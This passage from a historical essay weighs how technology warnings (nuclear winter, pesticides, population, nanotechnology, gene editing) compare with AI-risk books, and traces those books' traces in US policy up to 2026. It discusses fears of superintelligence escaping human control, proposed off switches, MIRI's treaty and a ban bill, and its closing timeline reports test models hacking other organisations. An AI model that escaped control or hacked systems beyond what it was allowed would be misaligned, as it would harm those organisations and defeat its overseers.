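That article appeared the day before the conference opened and nearly eight weeks before *Science* published the paper. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) compared this kind of timing to stock-market manipulation. The accusation is excessive, since the researchers had been circulating a longer draft among colleagues since March. But because the article came first, millions of people heard the conclusion before most scientists could check the calculation.

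The calculation was simple by later standards. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air in the middle of a continent, so it left out the warming effect of the oceans. A Soviet team, using a crude three-dimensional model that included the oceans, also found freezing temperatures on land. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, did their own study in August 1983. They assumed a war with some 6,300 warheads and found that average land temperatures in the northern hemisphere would fall by 5 to 10°C, with drops of up to 30°C inland.

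The Livermore team stressed the uncertainties but judged its results in "qualitative accord" with those of Sagan's group, according to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). The agreement matters because weapons scientists had no obvious wish to help the disarmament movement. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, wanted to refute the theory but conceded that the possibility "has not been excluded".

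Later models in the 1980s gave milder results. People began to talk of a "nuclear autumn" (The World, *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War*, 2016). Later forecasts were more severe again. Robock, Xia and colleagues explain in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (2023) that the early computers could not represent the upper atmosphere or run for long enough. Models that can do both show that the sun heats the smoke and lifts it, which keeps it in the atmosphere for years.

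Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that scientists remain divided, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) identifies major uncertainties at every stage. Much depends on inputs that scientists still dispute, such as how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Researchers could choose figures that suited them, and Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, argued that political interests had influenced both the models and the attacks on them.

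Robock and colleagues claim that the theory of nuclear winter helped to end the arms race. They have worked on it for decades and say they are proud of their part, so their claim needs checking against what the leaders said and did.

Ronald Reagan knew about the theory. In February 1985 he told the New York Times that a nuclear war might "wipe out the earth as we know it", and compared nuclear winter with the summer snow that had followed a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century. These remarks do not show that the theory changed his mind. In a 2026 article for Physics Today, *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, Robock, Xia and Mian say the research helped to motivate his 1985 declaration with Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". But Reagan had already used those words in a radio address in April 1982, a year and a half before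 the conference.

American war planners seem to have ignored the theory of nuclear winter. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023), in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, conclude that it had "very little—if any—impact" on US nuclear strategy. They attribute the reduction in the size and number of warheads instead to more accurate missiles, arms control and the end of the cold war. They also explain that a government might ignore a danger it believed in because no country can prevent a nuclear winter alone, and a country known to fear one more than its enemy does will be at a disadvantage in a crisis. They add that some officials were embarrassed at having missed the effect and came to resent the scientists who had found it, and that this resentment grew with Sagan's proposals to cut the world's arsenals from tens of thousands of warheads to perhaps 500 to 2,000.

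The evidence from Moscow is better. In a 2000 interview with Salon, *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*, Gorbachev said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us". Hindsight may have shaped that answer, since he was looking back fifteen years, was by then running an environmental organisation, and was talking about the environment. His remark to Reagan in 1988, when he named Sagan as a major influence, is harder to attribute to hindsight.

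Gorbachev credited the science, and few people who write warnings can say that of a decision-maker. He didn't credit *The Cold and the Dark*, though, and he didn't need an American book because Soviet scientists were running their own models. A failing economy and, after April 1986, the Chernobyl accident also helped persuade him that the arms race had to end. Nuclear winter was probably one of several reasons for him, and the book probably played only a small part in bringing the idea to people in power.

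### Pesticides

Rachel Carson was already famous for a bestseller about the sea when she wrote *Silent Spring* (1962). She had a master's degree in zoology and had worked for sixteen years as a biologist and writer at the US Fish and Wildlife Service. In the book she brought together other people's findings on pesticides and explained them beautifully. She hadn't developed pesticides or done laboratory research on them herself.

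Mart (2010), in *Rhetoric and Response*, describes how readers were ready for Carson's book. In 1957 the Department of Agriculture began spraying huge areas against gypsy moths and fire ants, and fish and birds died. Long Island residents sued to stop the spraying. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, frightened shoppers boycotted cranberries after a cancer-causing weedkiller was found on some of them. *Consumer Reports* remarked in 1963 that little in Carson's book was new, but that the material had been scattered among technical reports and speeches.

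Carson defined the problem as people poisoning a natural world they belonged to, and blamed the arrogant belief that they could control it. Her remedy was moderate: "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used," she wrote, and she complained of having to explain this repeatedly. The New Yorker printed long extracts from *Silent Spring* in June 1962. The book came out in September, was a Book-of-the-Month Club selection in October, and stayed on the bestseller lists into 1963.

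The government responded before the book went on sale. At a press conference on 29 August 1962, a reporter asked John F. Kennedy whether officials would look more closely at pesticides. He said they already were, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book". According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*, Kennedy had been disturbed by the extracts and asked his scientific advisers to investigate.

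*Use of Pesticides* (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1963) gave *Silent Spring* strong official support. The committee wrote that until the book appeared, "people were generally unaware of the toxicity of pesticides". It found that regulators had set residue limits for some chemicals, including dieldrin and aldrin, without establishing a dose that had no effect on animals. It recommended that the government aim to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides.

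Carson and the press took this as a vindication, though the advisers also spent several pages praising pesticides and insisted that their use must continue. The advisers could make precise recommendations because the government already regulated pesticides. The Department of Agriculture registered almost 500 compounds and the Food and Drug Administration set limits on residues in food, so the advisers only had to say which department should change what.

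Chemical companies fought back. *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*, also on the Environment & Society Portal, describes Monsanto's parody of Carson's opening chapter, set in a starving world without pesticides. Critics called her hysterical. Senator Abraham Ribicoff greeted her with "You are the lady who started all this" at hearings he held in 1963, the year before she died.

The ban on DDT came eight years after Rachel Carson's death, and lawyers played a large part in it. In 1969 the Department of Agriculture rejected a petition from the Environmental Defense Fund, a group of scientists and lawyers. The new Environmental Protection Agency took its first step against DDT in January 1971 only because a court had ordered it to, as the Los Angeles Times (2017) notes in correcting a claim that the agency banned the chemical at once. Its head, William Ruckelshaus, cancelled nearly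 all remaining uses in June 1972. Manufacturers sued, and an appeals court upheld his decision in December 1973, ending what the Environmental Law Reporter's *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974) calls a ten-year battle.

American farmers and officials had mostly stopped using DDT by the time the EPA banned it in 1972. According to the agency's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), use fell more than 80 percent, from a peak of nearly 80 million pounds in 1959, three years before *Silent Spring*, to about 13 million in 1971. The agency gave several reasons for the decline, including public concern, better alternatives and resistance among insects. The ban exempted public health uses, a few minor crops and exports.

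Historians now usually give Carson less credit than the popular story does. *The Myth of Silent Spring*, by Chad Montrie, traces American environmental protest to nineteenth-century factory towns. A New Republic review of Elena Conis's history of DDT calls the familiar account incomplete. Mart accepts that *Silent Spring* had an enormous effect on how Americans thought about nature, but asks why it had so little effect on farming, where pesticide use had doubled by 1994. Part of her answer is that Carson's moderation made her easy to agree with. Reviewers kept reassuring readers that she opposed only the misuse of pesticides, a position almost anyone could accept without giving anything up.

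Even so, Carson has the strongest evidence of influence of any author here. Within a year of her book's publication, a president named it as a reason for government action, and his advisers credited it with changing what the public knew.

### Population

Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who later worked with Sagan on *The Cold and the Dark*, first became famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968). He taught at Stanford and was an expert on butterflies, so he knew a lot about how animal populations grow and crash, but his expertise did not extend to farming or economics. His wife, Anne, wrote the book with him, though the publisher left her name off. His frequent appearances on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* helped it sell more than two million copies.

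Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opens with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicts that hundreds of millions of people will starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone does. Famines that decade probably killed a few million people, with the worst in Cambodia and Bangladesh. Ehrlich was especially gloomy about India, but Indian farmers were already planting new varieties of wheat, and the country's harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

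Ehrlich also lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon, who wagered in 1980 that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals worth $1,000 in total. By 1990 all five had fallen in price after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was somewhat lucky, because Ehrlich would have won over most other ten-year periods since 1900. The famine forecast was a much worse mistake. In a 2009 article, the Ehrlichs defended *The Population Bomb* for drawing attention to a real problem, and said its most serious flaw may have been too much optimism.

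Some of Ehrlich's remedies were ugly. He suggested taxing families for having more children, and wrote that the United States should have pressed India to sterilise every man with three or more. In 1976 the Indian government carried out a mass sterilisation campaign, often by force, and operated on more than six million men in a year. The book is hard to blame for this, because India had started a national family planning programme in 1952, and American foundations and aid officials had been pushing for lower birth rates since well before the book came out in 1968. Matthew Connelly's history of the movement, *Fatal Misconception* (2008), begins in the nineteenth century. Even Ehrlich's title came from a pamphlet that the businessman Hugh Moore had published in 1954.

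The link with China's one-child policy is weaker still. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced the policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist who came across European computer models of population on a trip abroad in 1978. His reasons for alarm were scientific and owed little to Ehrlich's paperback.

Ehrlich helped start an American pressure group, Zero Population Growth, in the year his book came out, and the book undoubtedly recruited members for it. But he mostly publicized the views of people who already held power and agreed with him. A popular book can still do harm that way, by making a cruel policy look like common sense.

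### Nanotechnology

Eric Drexler was an engineer in his early thirties, without a doctorate, when he published *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed machines the size of large molecules, called assemblers, that would build things by putting atoms where people wanted them. Nobody had built an assembler, but Drexler argued that they could make almost any product cheaply and repair the body from within.

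Assemblers could also build copies of themselves. Drexler asked readers to imagine one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, after which both machines start on the next copies. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines. He calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, if they hadn't run out of raw materials long before. He gave the name "grey goo" to the danger that tough copying machines, released by accident, could consume the living world.

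Like Good's intelligence explosion, this is correct arithmetic applied to a machine that might be impossible. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that it was impossible for two reasons. An assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction, and there wouldn't be room for them. The atoms would also stick to the fingers.

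Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers, and that living cells contain molecular machines that build proteins. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that those machines work in water and can't make steel or a computer chip. He ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children". Drexler won the narrow argument about fingers, because he had never proposed them. But cells show only that some molecular machines are possible, and forty years after the book nobody has made a general-purpose assembler.

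By the time they argued, fear of self-copying machines had spread far beyond Drexler's readers. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had written about them in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton had put a swarm of them in a thriller. After Prince Charles expressed concern, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their 2004 report set self-copying robots aside and concentrated on whether very small particles might be toxic. In America, a 2003 nanotechnology act mainly organised research funding. Drexler co-wrote a paper in 2004 arguing that useful assemblers would not need to copy themselves, and said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

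The historian Patrick McCray, in *The Visioneers* (2013), counts Drexler among the people who designed a future in some technical detail and then promoted it. Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology", but it was then taken over by chemists and materials scientists who wanted the funding and excitement without the robots. His work had more influence on the AI books. Kurzweil's version of immortality depends on tiny robots in the bloodstream, and Drexler later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

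### Gene editing

Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist at Berkeley, had a much stronger claim to authority than Drexler. In 2012 she, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to turn a bacterial defence system into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. The tool, CRISPR-Cas9, uses a short piece of RNA to find a matching sequence in the DNA, which a protein then cuts. To cut somewhere else, a scientist only has to change the RNA.

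Doudna wrote *A Crack in Creation* (2017) with Samuel Sternberg, her former doctoral student. Much of the book is hopeful about curing inherited diseases and improving crops. The alarming part concerns embryos, because a child born from an edited embryo would pass the changes on to later generations. Doudna describes a nightmare in which Adolf Hitler, with the face of a pig, asks her to explain the technology. She calls for public debate and caution about editing embryos, though she says she gradually became less opposed to it if it could be made safe.

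Most of the institutional response to gene editing came before Doudna's *A Crack in Creation* appeared in June 2017. Like Oppenheimer in 1946, Doudna used her reputation to bring people together. In January 2015 she organised a small meeting in California, which included scientists who had taken part in a conference on the safety of genetic engineering forty years earlier. They publicly called for researchers not to edit embryos for use in pregnancy while society discussed the practice. An international summit followed in December, and the same month Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of such embryos.

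The meetings and the book did not stop He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. He knew Doudna and had attended a 2017 meeting in Berkeley that she helped organise, so he must have heard the case for caution. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Doudna had a stake in CRISPR as well as expertise in it. She had co-founded companies to use it, and her university was fighting another research institute over the patents while she told readers the story of the discovery. She knew what the tool could do, but she was one well-informed citizen among many on how society should use it, which is roughly what she says herself. Historians have had little time to judge what the book changed, and its effects will always be hard to separate from those of everything else she did.

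### Comparing them with the AI books

The table sets the six cases beside three of the AI books, judging each by what people knew when it came out.

| Book | Was harm already visible? | Did the authors build the technology? | Was the remedy specific? | Did a regulator exist? | Could people check the forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One World or None* (1946) | Yes, in Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Yes, several of them | Partly: international control, in several versions | Not yet | Yes, partly by 1949 |
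| *The Cold and the Dark* (1984) | No | No | Yes: Sagan wanted a limit on warheads | No international one | Only with models, short of a war |
| *Silent Spring* (1962) | Yes, in dead birds and fish | No | Fairly: fewer persistent poisons | Yes, two federal agencies | Yes |
| *The Population Bomb* (1968) | Partly, in recent food shortages | Does not apply | Yes, including coercion | No | Yes, and the main one failed |
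| *Engines of Creation* (1986) | No | No | Partly: safer designs and defences | No | Hardly |
| *A Crack in Creation* (2017) | Not in edited babies | Yes | Partly: caution and debate | Yes | Yes, from 2018 |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | No | No | Partly: research on control | No | Not yet |
| *Human Compatible* (2019) | Some, on social media | He works in the field | Yes: a different way to design machines | Hardly | Partly |
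| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Some, in chatbots | No | Yes: a treaty with numerical limits | Only a start, mainly in Europe | The main one only by taking the risk |

Six cases are too few to establish what makes a warning succeed, but they rule out some simple explanations. High sales aren't enough, since Ehrlich sold at least twenty times as many copies as the atomic scientists and his main claim was wrong. A writer also doesn't need to have built the technology, since Carson hadn't.

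A president who wanted to respond to Carson could act immediately. Officials already registered pesticides, so his advisers could tell them to register fewer. Bostrom's readers in government had no such office to instruct in 2014, even if they agreed with the whole book. Specific proposals don't solve this problem by themselves. Sagan could name the number of warheads he wanted, but he got no closer to it because both superpowers would have had to agree. Yudkowsky and Soares face the same obstacle with their proposed limits on computing.

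*Engines of Creation* is the most worrying comparison for the AI authors because Drexler, like them, reasoned carefully from an imagined machine that could improve or multiply without limit. His assemblers still don't exist, whereas AI has advanced faster than most experts expected. That progress supports the AI authors' claim that very capable machines are possible, but it isn't evidence of what such machines would do.

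### Are AI authors today's atomic scientists?

Christopher Nolan, the director of the film *Oppenheimer*, said in 2023 that leading AI researchers told him they were having their own "Oppenheimer moment". The comparison is common and has some merit. In both cases, specialists feared a technology their own field had produced, and thought rival countries would race to get it unless they agreed not to. The claim that there is no secret also applies fairly well to AI, because several companies in more than one country know how to train a powerful AI.

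The comparison with Oppenheimer suits Geoffrey Hinton best, because he helped to develop the technology he now warns about. It hardly suits Bostrom, Tegmark or Yudkowsky, whose warnings rest on arguments about machines that other people would build. Russell is in between, since he taught a generation of AI researchers but did not build the systems that now worry him. The outsiders may still be right, but they can't claim the trust people gave Oppenheimer for knowing how the bomb worked.

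*One World or None* appeared after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and no serious person disputed what the bomb did. The book's opponents disagreed with it about politics, such as whether to trust the Russians. Experts on superintelligence still disagree about whether the machine would attack anyone, so an author warning about it has to argue that the danger is real before turning to the political questions the physicists started with.

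The physicists of summer 1939 are a better comparison than those of 1946. Nobody had made an atomic bomb, but Leo Szilard had seen that a chain reaction might make one possible, and he was afraid that Germany would build one first. He persuaded Einstein to sign a letter to Franklin Roosevelt, which helped to start the American programme. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky and the founding of OpenAI describes a similar effect, in which ambitious people learn that a weapon might be possible from a warning about it.

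The argument about nuclear winter is even closer in structure to the one about superintelligence. Sagan and his colleagues predicted a global disaster from models and could not test the whole prediction without causing the disaster. Critics attacked the assumptions, and each side suspected the other's politics. But climate scientists could test parts of the theory, and have, for example, watched smoke from large forest fires reach the stratosphere. The same physics applies to any amount of smoke, but AI researchers can't assume that a stronger system will behave like the weaker ones they test.

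Nuclear weapons and AI call for different remedies because they require different materials. A country that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that make them are large and hard to hide. But a thief who copies a trained AI model can run it on ordinary commercial computers. Chip controls like those proposed in MIRI's draft treaty can make the model harder to train, but can do much less once someone has copied it.

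The American government owned the country's atomic bombs in 1946, so the scientists were asking their former employer to change its policy. AI is much more like pesticides, because private companies own the leading systems and earn a great deal of money from products that millions of people like using. Carson's opponents could say that if people followed her advice, farmers would lose their crops and everyone else would lose cheap food. AI companies can make a similar argument about medicine and jobs.

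Supporters of an AI treaty sometimes cite the atomic scientists as an encouraging example, but the physicists failed to get the international control they wanted. They failed even though the harm was visible, experts agreed on the basic facts, and they had an adviser on the committee that wrote the American plan. The first treaty to restrict nuclear testing came in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war.

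## The policy record: where the books appear in government decisions

The first AI book to attract much attention in Washington was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who pioneered programs based on human specialists' rules of thumb, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. It described a ten-year project, announced by the Japanese trade ministry in 1981, to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge and understand speech. Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned that America could lose its lead in computing and proposed a national centre for the new technology. They mostly welcomed intelligent machines but worried that Japan would own them.

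In October 1983, some months after the book came out, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published a plan called Strategic Computing. DARPA spent about a billion dollars on it over ten years, and its targets included a self-driving vehicle and a computer assistant for fighter pilots. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, traces the plan to Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office and was already drafting it in 1982. Also in 1982, American computer firms founded a joint research company, and a British committee recommended what became the Alvey programme. Both were responses to Japan's announcement, which was public knowledge without the book.

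DARPA's leaders found the Japanese threat useful when they asked Congress for money, and a readable book about it must have helped. This counts as reuse, the second of the four grades. Only one proposal, a national centre, could have been clearly traced to Feigenbaum and McCorduck, and the government never built it.

### Kurzweil and the nanotechnology act

The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which Congress passed in 2003, requires officials to consider the ethical and social concerns that nanotechnology raises, including its possible use in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

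Ray Kurzweil had testified on the bill that April, at a hearing recorded in the House Science Committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). He told the committee that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most of it would be nanotechnology by the 2020s (*Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). He also said people had a moral duty to continue the research because there was still so much suffering to overcome. Geraci quotes him adding that humanity was "not staying with the limitations of biology".

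The clause about AI began with Brad Sherman, then on the committee. About three weeks after the hearing, he won an amendment adding the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence" to the subjects that researchers on societal concerns should study, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*. He and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, also asked for 5 percent of the research money to go to social and ethical questions, the share set aside in the Human Genome Project, but the committee refused, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Nanotech Bill Picks Up Some Passengers, Moves On To Full House* (2003).

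In *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, updated in 2013, Sherman (2007) says the "consensus of experts testifying" was that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. A footnote identifies the hearing as the one held in April 2003. Kurzweil was the only one of the four witnesses known for work on AI. Twenty-five years from 2003 is 2028, one year before his usual date for human-level machines, so the consensus was probably in large part his own forecast.

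This case belongs to the third grade, credit. It is the best-documented case in the record, because a legislator cited a source for his belief and had already changed the wording of a bill. But Sherman credited a hearing, not a book. He may also have held the idea before the hearing, and there were other sources of alarm. Lifeboat Foundation's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) describes the committee arguing about grey goo and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, and reports that witnesses had been asked to address such scenarios.

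Another witness, the political theorist Langdon Winner, had at least as much success. He suggested panels of ordinary citizens to discuss nanotechnology, and he reports in *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (2003) that the House adopted a version of the idea within a month. Winner wasn't promoting a bestseller. A witness with a specific suggestion can affect a bill that is still being written, even without a famous book.

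The clause on AI had little visible effect after it became law. The act also ordered a study of responsible development, which was to cover the use of nanotechnology in AI among other things, but the National Research Council's 2006 report concentrated on health, safety and the environment.

### Did Kurzweil help to double the budget?

Geraci makes the larger claim that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. The dates count against this. The U.S. Senate's *S. 189* (2003), the bill that became the act, dates from January 2003, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 766* (2003) from February. When Kurzweil spoke in April, the House bill had already had a hearing, and Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech hearing gets Congress thinking on a grand small scale* reported that it was "not controversial". IBM urged the committee to pass it.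 Much of the testimony was about how fast foreign governments were investing, the same argument Feigenbaum and McCorduck had made about a different technology.

Federal spending on nanotechnology doesn't fit well either. It nearly doubled before Kurzweil testified, from $464 million in the 2001 budget year to $863 million in 2003, and then took until about 2009 to double again.

The claim probably comes from the act itself. Carlson (2003), in *Congress Greenlights Nanotechnology R&D Measure*, puts its total at nearly $3.7 billion. Over four years, that is about $920 million a year for five agencies that had together been spending roughly half as much. But the act only authorised the money, that is, it gave Congress permission to spend it, and the yearly budgets came in lower. Geraci's phrase "and others" also covers many people. If it includes IBM, the White House and the senators who wrote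 the bill, he is right that advocacy mattered, but Kurzweil's share of the credit becomes very small.

Geraci gives a clearer example, a 2007 paper from Congress's Joint Economic Committee titled *Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner than You Think*. It refers to Kurzweil, discusses the singularity, and concludes that "it is difficult to overestimate" what nanotechnology will mean for society. This counts as reuse because the argument had reached an official document. The committee's senior Republican released the study while Democrats controlled Congress, and it isn't known to have led to a bill.

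Geraci also describes conferences that the National Science Foundation sponsored from 2001, where participants discussed uploading minds and merging with machines. The organisers were Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, and William Bainbridge, who ran one of its computing programmes and later helped found a group devoted to mind uploading. Both were enthusiasts who already had government jobs, so they didn't need a popular book to persuade them, but Kurzweil's books may have given them a respectable author to cite.

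### Bostrom's famous readers

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had more powerful readers than any earlier book on the subject. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He had already said in a television interview that June, a few weeks before the book was published, that AI could have a dangerous outcome. Bill Gates recommended the book at a conference in China in March 2015.

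In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark had helped to found. That summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research projects on keeping AI safe. Musk had praised Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* five months before the gift, so there is a fairly good case for crediting the book with influencing him, though this was a private decision and not a government one. Tegmark also has a claim to credit, because he had invited Musk to a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, and the gift came within days of it.

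In October 2016, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* described the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control, but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fear was justified. Barack Obama made a similar point to *Wired* that month, saying "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world".

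Bostrom would have disagreed with the conclusion, but the report is some evidence of agenda-setting, because officials evidently thought they had to say something about superintelligence. In a companion plan for federal research, officials went further and called for work on long-term safety, including the safety of systems that rewrite their own software. They could have found these ideas in *Superintelligence*, or in an open letter on research priorities that thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, had signed the year before. AI had also made front-page news independently of any book in March 2016, when a Google DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

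Some of the language from those years is still in use. In June 2025 Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that the designers of advanced AI were buying remote bunkers and "talking about 'summoning the demon.'" Musk had used that phrase in a talk at MIT in October 2014, two months after recommending Bostrom's book. Beall's testimony is too weak a link to count as evidence of the book's influence, but it shows how a borrowed phrase can keep a frame in use for a decade after people stop mentioning its source.

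### Russell in person

Stuart Russell appears in the policy record much more than his book *Human Compatible* does. He gave the BBC's annual Reith Lectures in 2021, testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and attended the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England, that November. All of this came after the book, which no doubt helped him get invited. But he had also written the standard AI textbook, and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments wanted to hear from AI experts.

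Russell's requests to the senators are more informative than their invitation to him. *Human Compatible* proposes a new kind of machine that is uncertain about what people want. In the Senate, Russell proposed measures that a legislature can enact: a regulator, a compulsory off switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and the power to take offending products off the market. If Congress ever adopts them, the credit should go to his testimony, because a senator who had read only the book would have found a research programme in it.

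The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley Park is the widest official use of these authors' vocabulary. It warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that few diplomats would have understood in 2014. By 2023, though, AI companies commonly used "alignment" to describe the problem, and the British prime minister had met the heads of three of them that May. Researchers and executives had also signed two widely reported open letters that spring, one calling for a pause in AI development and the other warning of the risk of extinction.

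Officials don't always get their worries about AI from experts, either. When Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain and found plenty more to worry about. By the standard this section applies to books, the film would also be credited as an influence.

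### Sherman's twenty-year-old speech

The hearing at which Sherman held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was almost certainly the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, on 14 January 2026. He sits on that committee, and the hearing's subject matches his post about chip sales. The date also fits, because *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey of Congress inspired by his gesture, appeared two days later. The witnesses were two former deputy national security advisers and an economist. The hearing's title presents AI as a race against China, much as *The Fifth Generation* presented it as a race against Japan.

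Comparison with Sherman's 2007 speech shows what the book added to his thinking. In the speech, he already described intelligent computers helping to design more intelligent ones in "a positive feedback loop". He warned that somebody would let a dangerous computer out of its box for a good stock tip. He took comfort from his washing machine, which didn't seem to care whether he turned it off. He had also urged DARPA to develop computers that would be useful without becoming self-aware or ambitious. Sherman's *Statement for the Committee on Science, Space, & Technology* (2019) repeated much of the speech's text.

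Congressman Brad Sherman's June 2026 speech at UCLA, which his office published, still includes the stock tip and the genetically engineered mammal that will beat your children at the law school entrance exam, though the animal now weighs 1,000 pounds instead of 2,000. Sherman gives Yudkowsky and Soares two sentences and seems to have taken only the title from their book. He says they expect a self-aware AI to find humanity "annoying and threatening", but they argue that a machine could kill people without having any feelings about them.

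What Sherman asks for in legislation hasn't changed either. The amendment he offered in June 2026 asks for much the same research he urged on DARPA almost twenty years before. It is also only a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, but Sherman told the UCLA graduates that even a pause was unlikely. The book's influence on him therefore stays at the lowest grade, a mention. Several people who had worked on AI risk for years were surprised to learn that he existed, so his concern apparently owed little to their movement.

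Potentially stronger evidence comes from a December fundraising appeal, in which MIRI (2025) wrote that "various U.S. Members of Congress" had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. This would count as credit if the members had said so publicly, but MIRI was asking for $6 million and relaying private compliments from people it didn't name. The compliments may also have been courtesy, since politicians are generally polite to visiting authors. MIRI is fairly candid, though, and adds that it "remains to be seen" how much this will turn into action.

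MIRI also found its conversations with policymakers more productive than a year earlier. The book may be one reason, and another may be that Congress had begun to change before it came out. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes the June 2025 hearing where Beall testified as showing an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it's safe".

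At the same hearing, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, explained that programmers no longer write each rule an AI follows, because "the system itself effectively writes the rules". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* highlights the remark. It closely resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "grown, not crafted", but Moran said it three months before their book was published, so the resemblance is not evidence that the book influenced him.

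Some members of Congress have their own sources of information. *What Washington Says About AGI* found that three of the members most concerned about AI safety have technical training. Bill Foster used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

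The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the bill closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and the United States would commit to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. The bill has not become law.

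The summary names no book, but one of its two definitions closely resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty, published on the book's website a year earlier. The summary's definition covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The treaty's is almost identical but has "destruction" in place of "disempowerment". This may be a coincidence, since there are few ways to word the idea, but it is more likely that somebody who worked on the bill had read MIRI's draft or something derived from it.

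The bill's other definition comes from a different source. It covers AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities across a broad range of tasks. Biden's 2023 executive order used nearly the same wording for powerful models. The bill's drafters seem to have adapted existing language, as legislative drafters usually do.

That second definition sets a much lower threshold than any of the books. A machine that matches people at many kinds of work would count as superintelligent, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. MIRI's treaty avoids this by limiting the computing power used in training, which an inspector can measure. The sponsors' summary has no such limit. So the bill addresses the problem the book describes and adopts the outline of its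 remedy, but leaves out the part that MIRI's researchers had worked out most carefully. It counts as reuse, though it draws more on the campaign's website than on the printed book.

To go higher than that, the book would have to beat a good deal of competition:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Members of a House committee ask witnesses about losing control of AI |
| July 2025 | Sanders tells Gizmodo that knowledgeable people fear humans won't be able to control AI |
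| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes out |
| October 2025 | An open letter organised by Tegmark's institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence |
| By August 2026 | Test models from OpenAI and Anthropic hack other organisations |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar announce their ban |
| 16 September 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton addresses a briefing for senators led by Sanders |
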